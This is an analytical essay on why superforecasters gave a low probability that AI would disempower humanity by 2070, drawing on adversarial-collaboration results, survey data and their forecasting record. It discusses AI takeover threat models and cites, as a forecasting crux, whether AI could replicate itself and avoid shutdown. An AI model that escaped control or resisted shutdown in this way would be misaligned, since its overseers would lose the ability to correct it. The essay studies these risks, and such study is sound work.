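In the final round, the group's direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying its median estimates for each step. The gap may reflect the fallacy, but multiplying medians can mislead in either direction. In the first round, the product of the medians was 0.9%, three times the median overall estimate of 0.3%. Even if the fallacy explained the whole gap in the final round, and all of it came from the disempowerment step, the right figure for that step would be about 24%.

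### Why superforecasters expect humans to keep control

Superforecasters explained their doubts about AI catastrophe in a separate project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. They forecast existential catastrophe by 2100, so their reasons don't correspond exactly to the disempowerment step, but several are relevant to it.

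The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the sceptics' median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

Carlsmith's premise has a deadline of 2070, so expecting slow change lowers the estimate even for someone who thinks humans might eventually be disempowered. Suppose a trillion-dollar failure is equally likely in any year between 2030 and 2070, and 20% of such failures lead to disempowerment, but always 30 years later. Only failures in the first ten years, a quarter of the total, could lead to disempowerment by 2070, so the estimate would be 5%.

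Timing doesn't explain everything, though. Good Judgment's group gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply a 2.4% risk by 2200, which is only about two and a half times their 1% estimate for 2070, despite the extra 130 years.

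The sceptics also expected society to respond better to dangers from advanced AI, though people can expect a good response and still expect many disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. The damage threshold is a tenth of Carlsmith's trillion dollars, and the forecasts cover accidents and human misuse, but they show that superforecasters aren't generally complacent about AI.

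In the same survey, both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The models had already been released, so the order didn't meet the survey's definition, but it is a recent example of a government intervening. The order is weaker evidence about the disempowerment step, because withdrawing one model doesn't make the next one safe.

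Some sceptics doubted that an AI could kill every living person. That doubt matters less here than it did in the institute's project, since people can lose control without dying. Some thought that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intellectual ones, an objection that applies to disempowerment as well as extinction.

The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many logical steps. That is sensible in general, but it gives less support to a low answer here, because the question already assumes that the first four premises have come true and forecasters should doubt only what remains. Good Judgment's group gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, so it can't have applied this distrust evenly across the argument.

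A forecaster who distrusts theory may start from past frequencies instead. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1 in 21, or just under 5%, after 19 disasters without a case of disempowerment. Nobody reports that the superforecasters used this calculation, but it shows how someone could reach a figure like theirs by treating an AI failure as another large disaster. However, the earlier disasters weren't caused by anything trying to take power, so there's no obvious set of past cases to count.

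### What weeks of argument changed

At the start of the institute's project, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't the reason they changed their forecasts.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This answers a complaint from a participant in the institute's earlier, larger forecasting tournament, who said there had been barely any arguing in his part of it.

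The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or news about lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that reassured one group might not reassure the other.

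The two groups were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. Many such outcomes wouldn't involve disempowerment. Still, much of the disagreement was about when AI might do severe harm, and that shows strongly in answers to a question with a 2070 deadline.

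The lack of movement can support either side. In the comments on the institute's post, one reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and so needs a longer argument than someone predicting more of the same. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is too. I think the reply is a good reason for lower confidence, though it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

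### How far their record reaches

Superforecasters have earned more trust than most people who make predictions. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that the Good Judgment Project won a US government forecasting tournament by a wide margin each year. It moved probabilities faster than its rivals did, towards 0 for events that didn't happen and towards 1 for events that did. Superforecasters are also a useful check on Carlsmith's reviewers, because Good Judgment recruited them for their forecasting records rather than their interest in AI risk.

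Knowing good forecasting methods evidently doesn't settle how likely this step is. Kokotajlo, the most pessimistic reviewer to give a figure for it, knew the research on those methods well. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), he treated the project as important evidence about how to make accurate predictions. Two years later he put the probability of disempowerment at 95%.

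Superforecasters' track record also covers a different kind of question from this one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as accurate over short time horizons, and evidence on longer ones is scarce. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So specialist knowledge can help with some long-range questions, but we have no general rule for telling whether questions about AI are among them.

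Small probabilities are hard to check, even on short-term questions. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 independent events, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens even if 5% is exactly right. The estimate would look clearly too high only if about 60 such events all failed to happen. The disempowerment step may never be tested even once. It is the fifth premise, and it can be scored only if the first four come true. By the superforecasters' own estimates, there is about a 90% chance that they won't all do so by 2070.

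The superforecasters scored badly on their forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and overlapped with Good Judgment's first round. The table shows the average probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
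|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters did about as well as the experts across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear weapons, so their weakness seems specific to AI progress.

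That weakness matters most for the first premise, to which they already gave 80%. It could also affect the disempowerment step, because faster progress leaves less time for correction. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress.

If the same ratio applied to disempowerment, the chance might be 3% with slow progress and 15% with rapid progress. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-six chance would then arrive at 5%. If that chance should have been two in three, their answer would rise to 11%. On these assumptions, being wrong about speed could double the superforecasters' figure, but to get close to 40% they would also have to be wrong about how well people can respond when progress is rapid.

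### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith said he had updated only "somewhat" towards the superforecasters. The arguments in their written reviews hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think AI risk is lower than he does.

He saw a problem with relying on the arguments alone. People often agree on which considerations matter but disagree about how much weight to give them, and he thought good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in choosing the weights. If so, their estimates may reflect skill that their written arguments don't show. He was less willing to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he saw as substantially a question of ethics.

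Carlsmith also accepted that lower numbers from the superforecasters had to make him less worried if higher ones would have made him more worried. How much less depends on how surprising the low numbers were. Suppose someone is evenly split between a pessimistic view that puts the chance of disempowerment at 70% and an optimistic one that puts it at 10%, so their overall estimate is 40%. If superforecasters would give a low number 95% of the time when the optimistic view is right and 70% of the time when the pessimistic view is right, hearing a low number should reduce the estimate only to about 35%. If they would give a low number just 20% of the time when the pessimistic view is right, the estimate should fall to about 20%.

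Carlsmith's small update makes sense if superforecasters would have been sceptical of this argument whether or not it was right. Their habit of expecting slow change and their underestimates of AI progress are some evidence that they would have been. Someone who thinks superforecasters' skill carries over to unprecedented questions should update much more, though on these numbers even that person would end up well above 5%.
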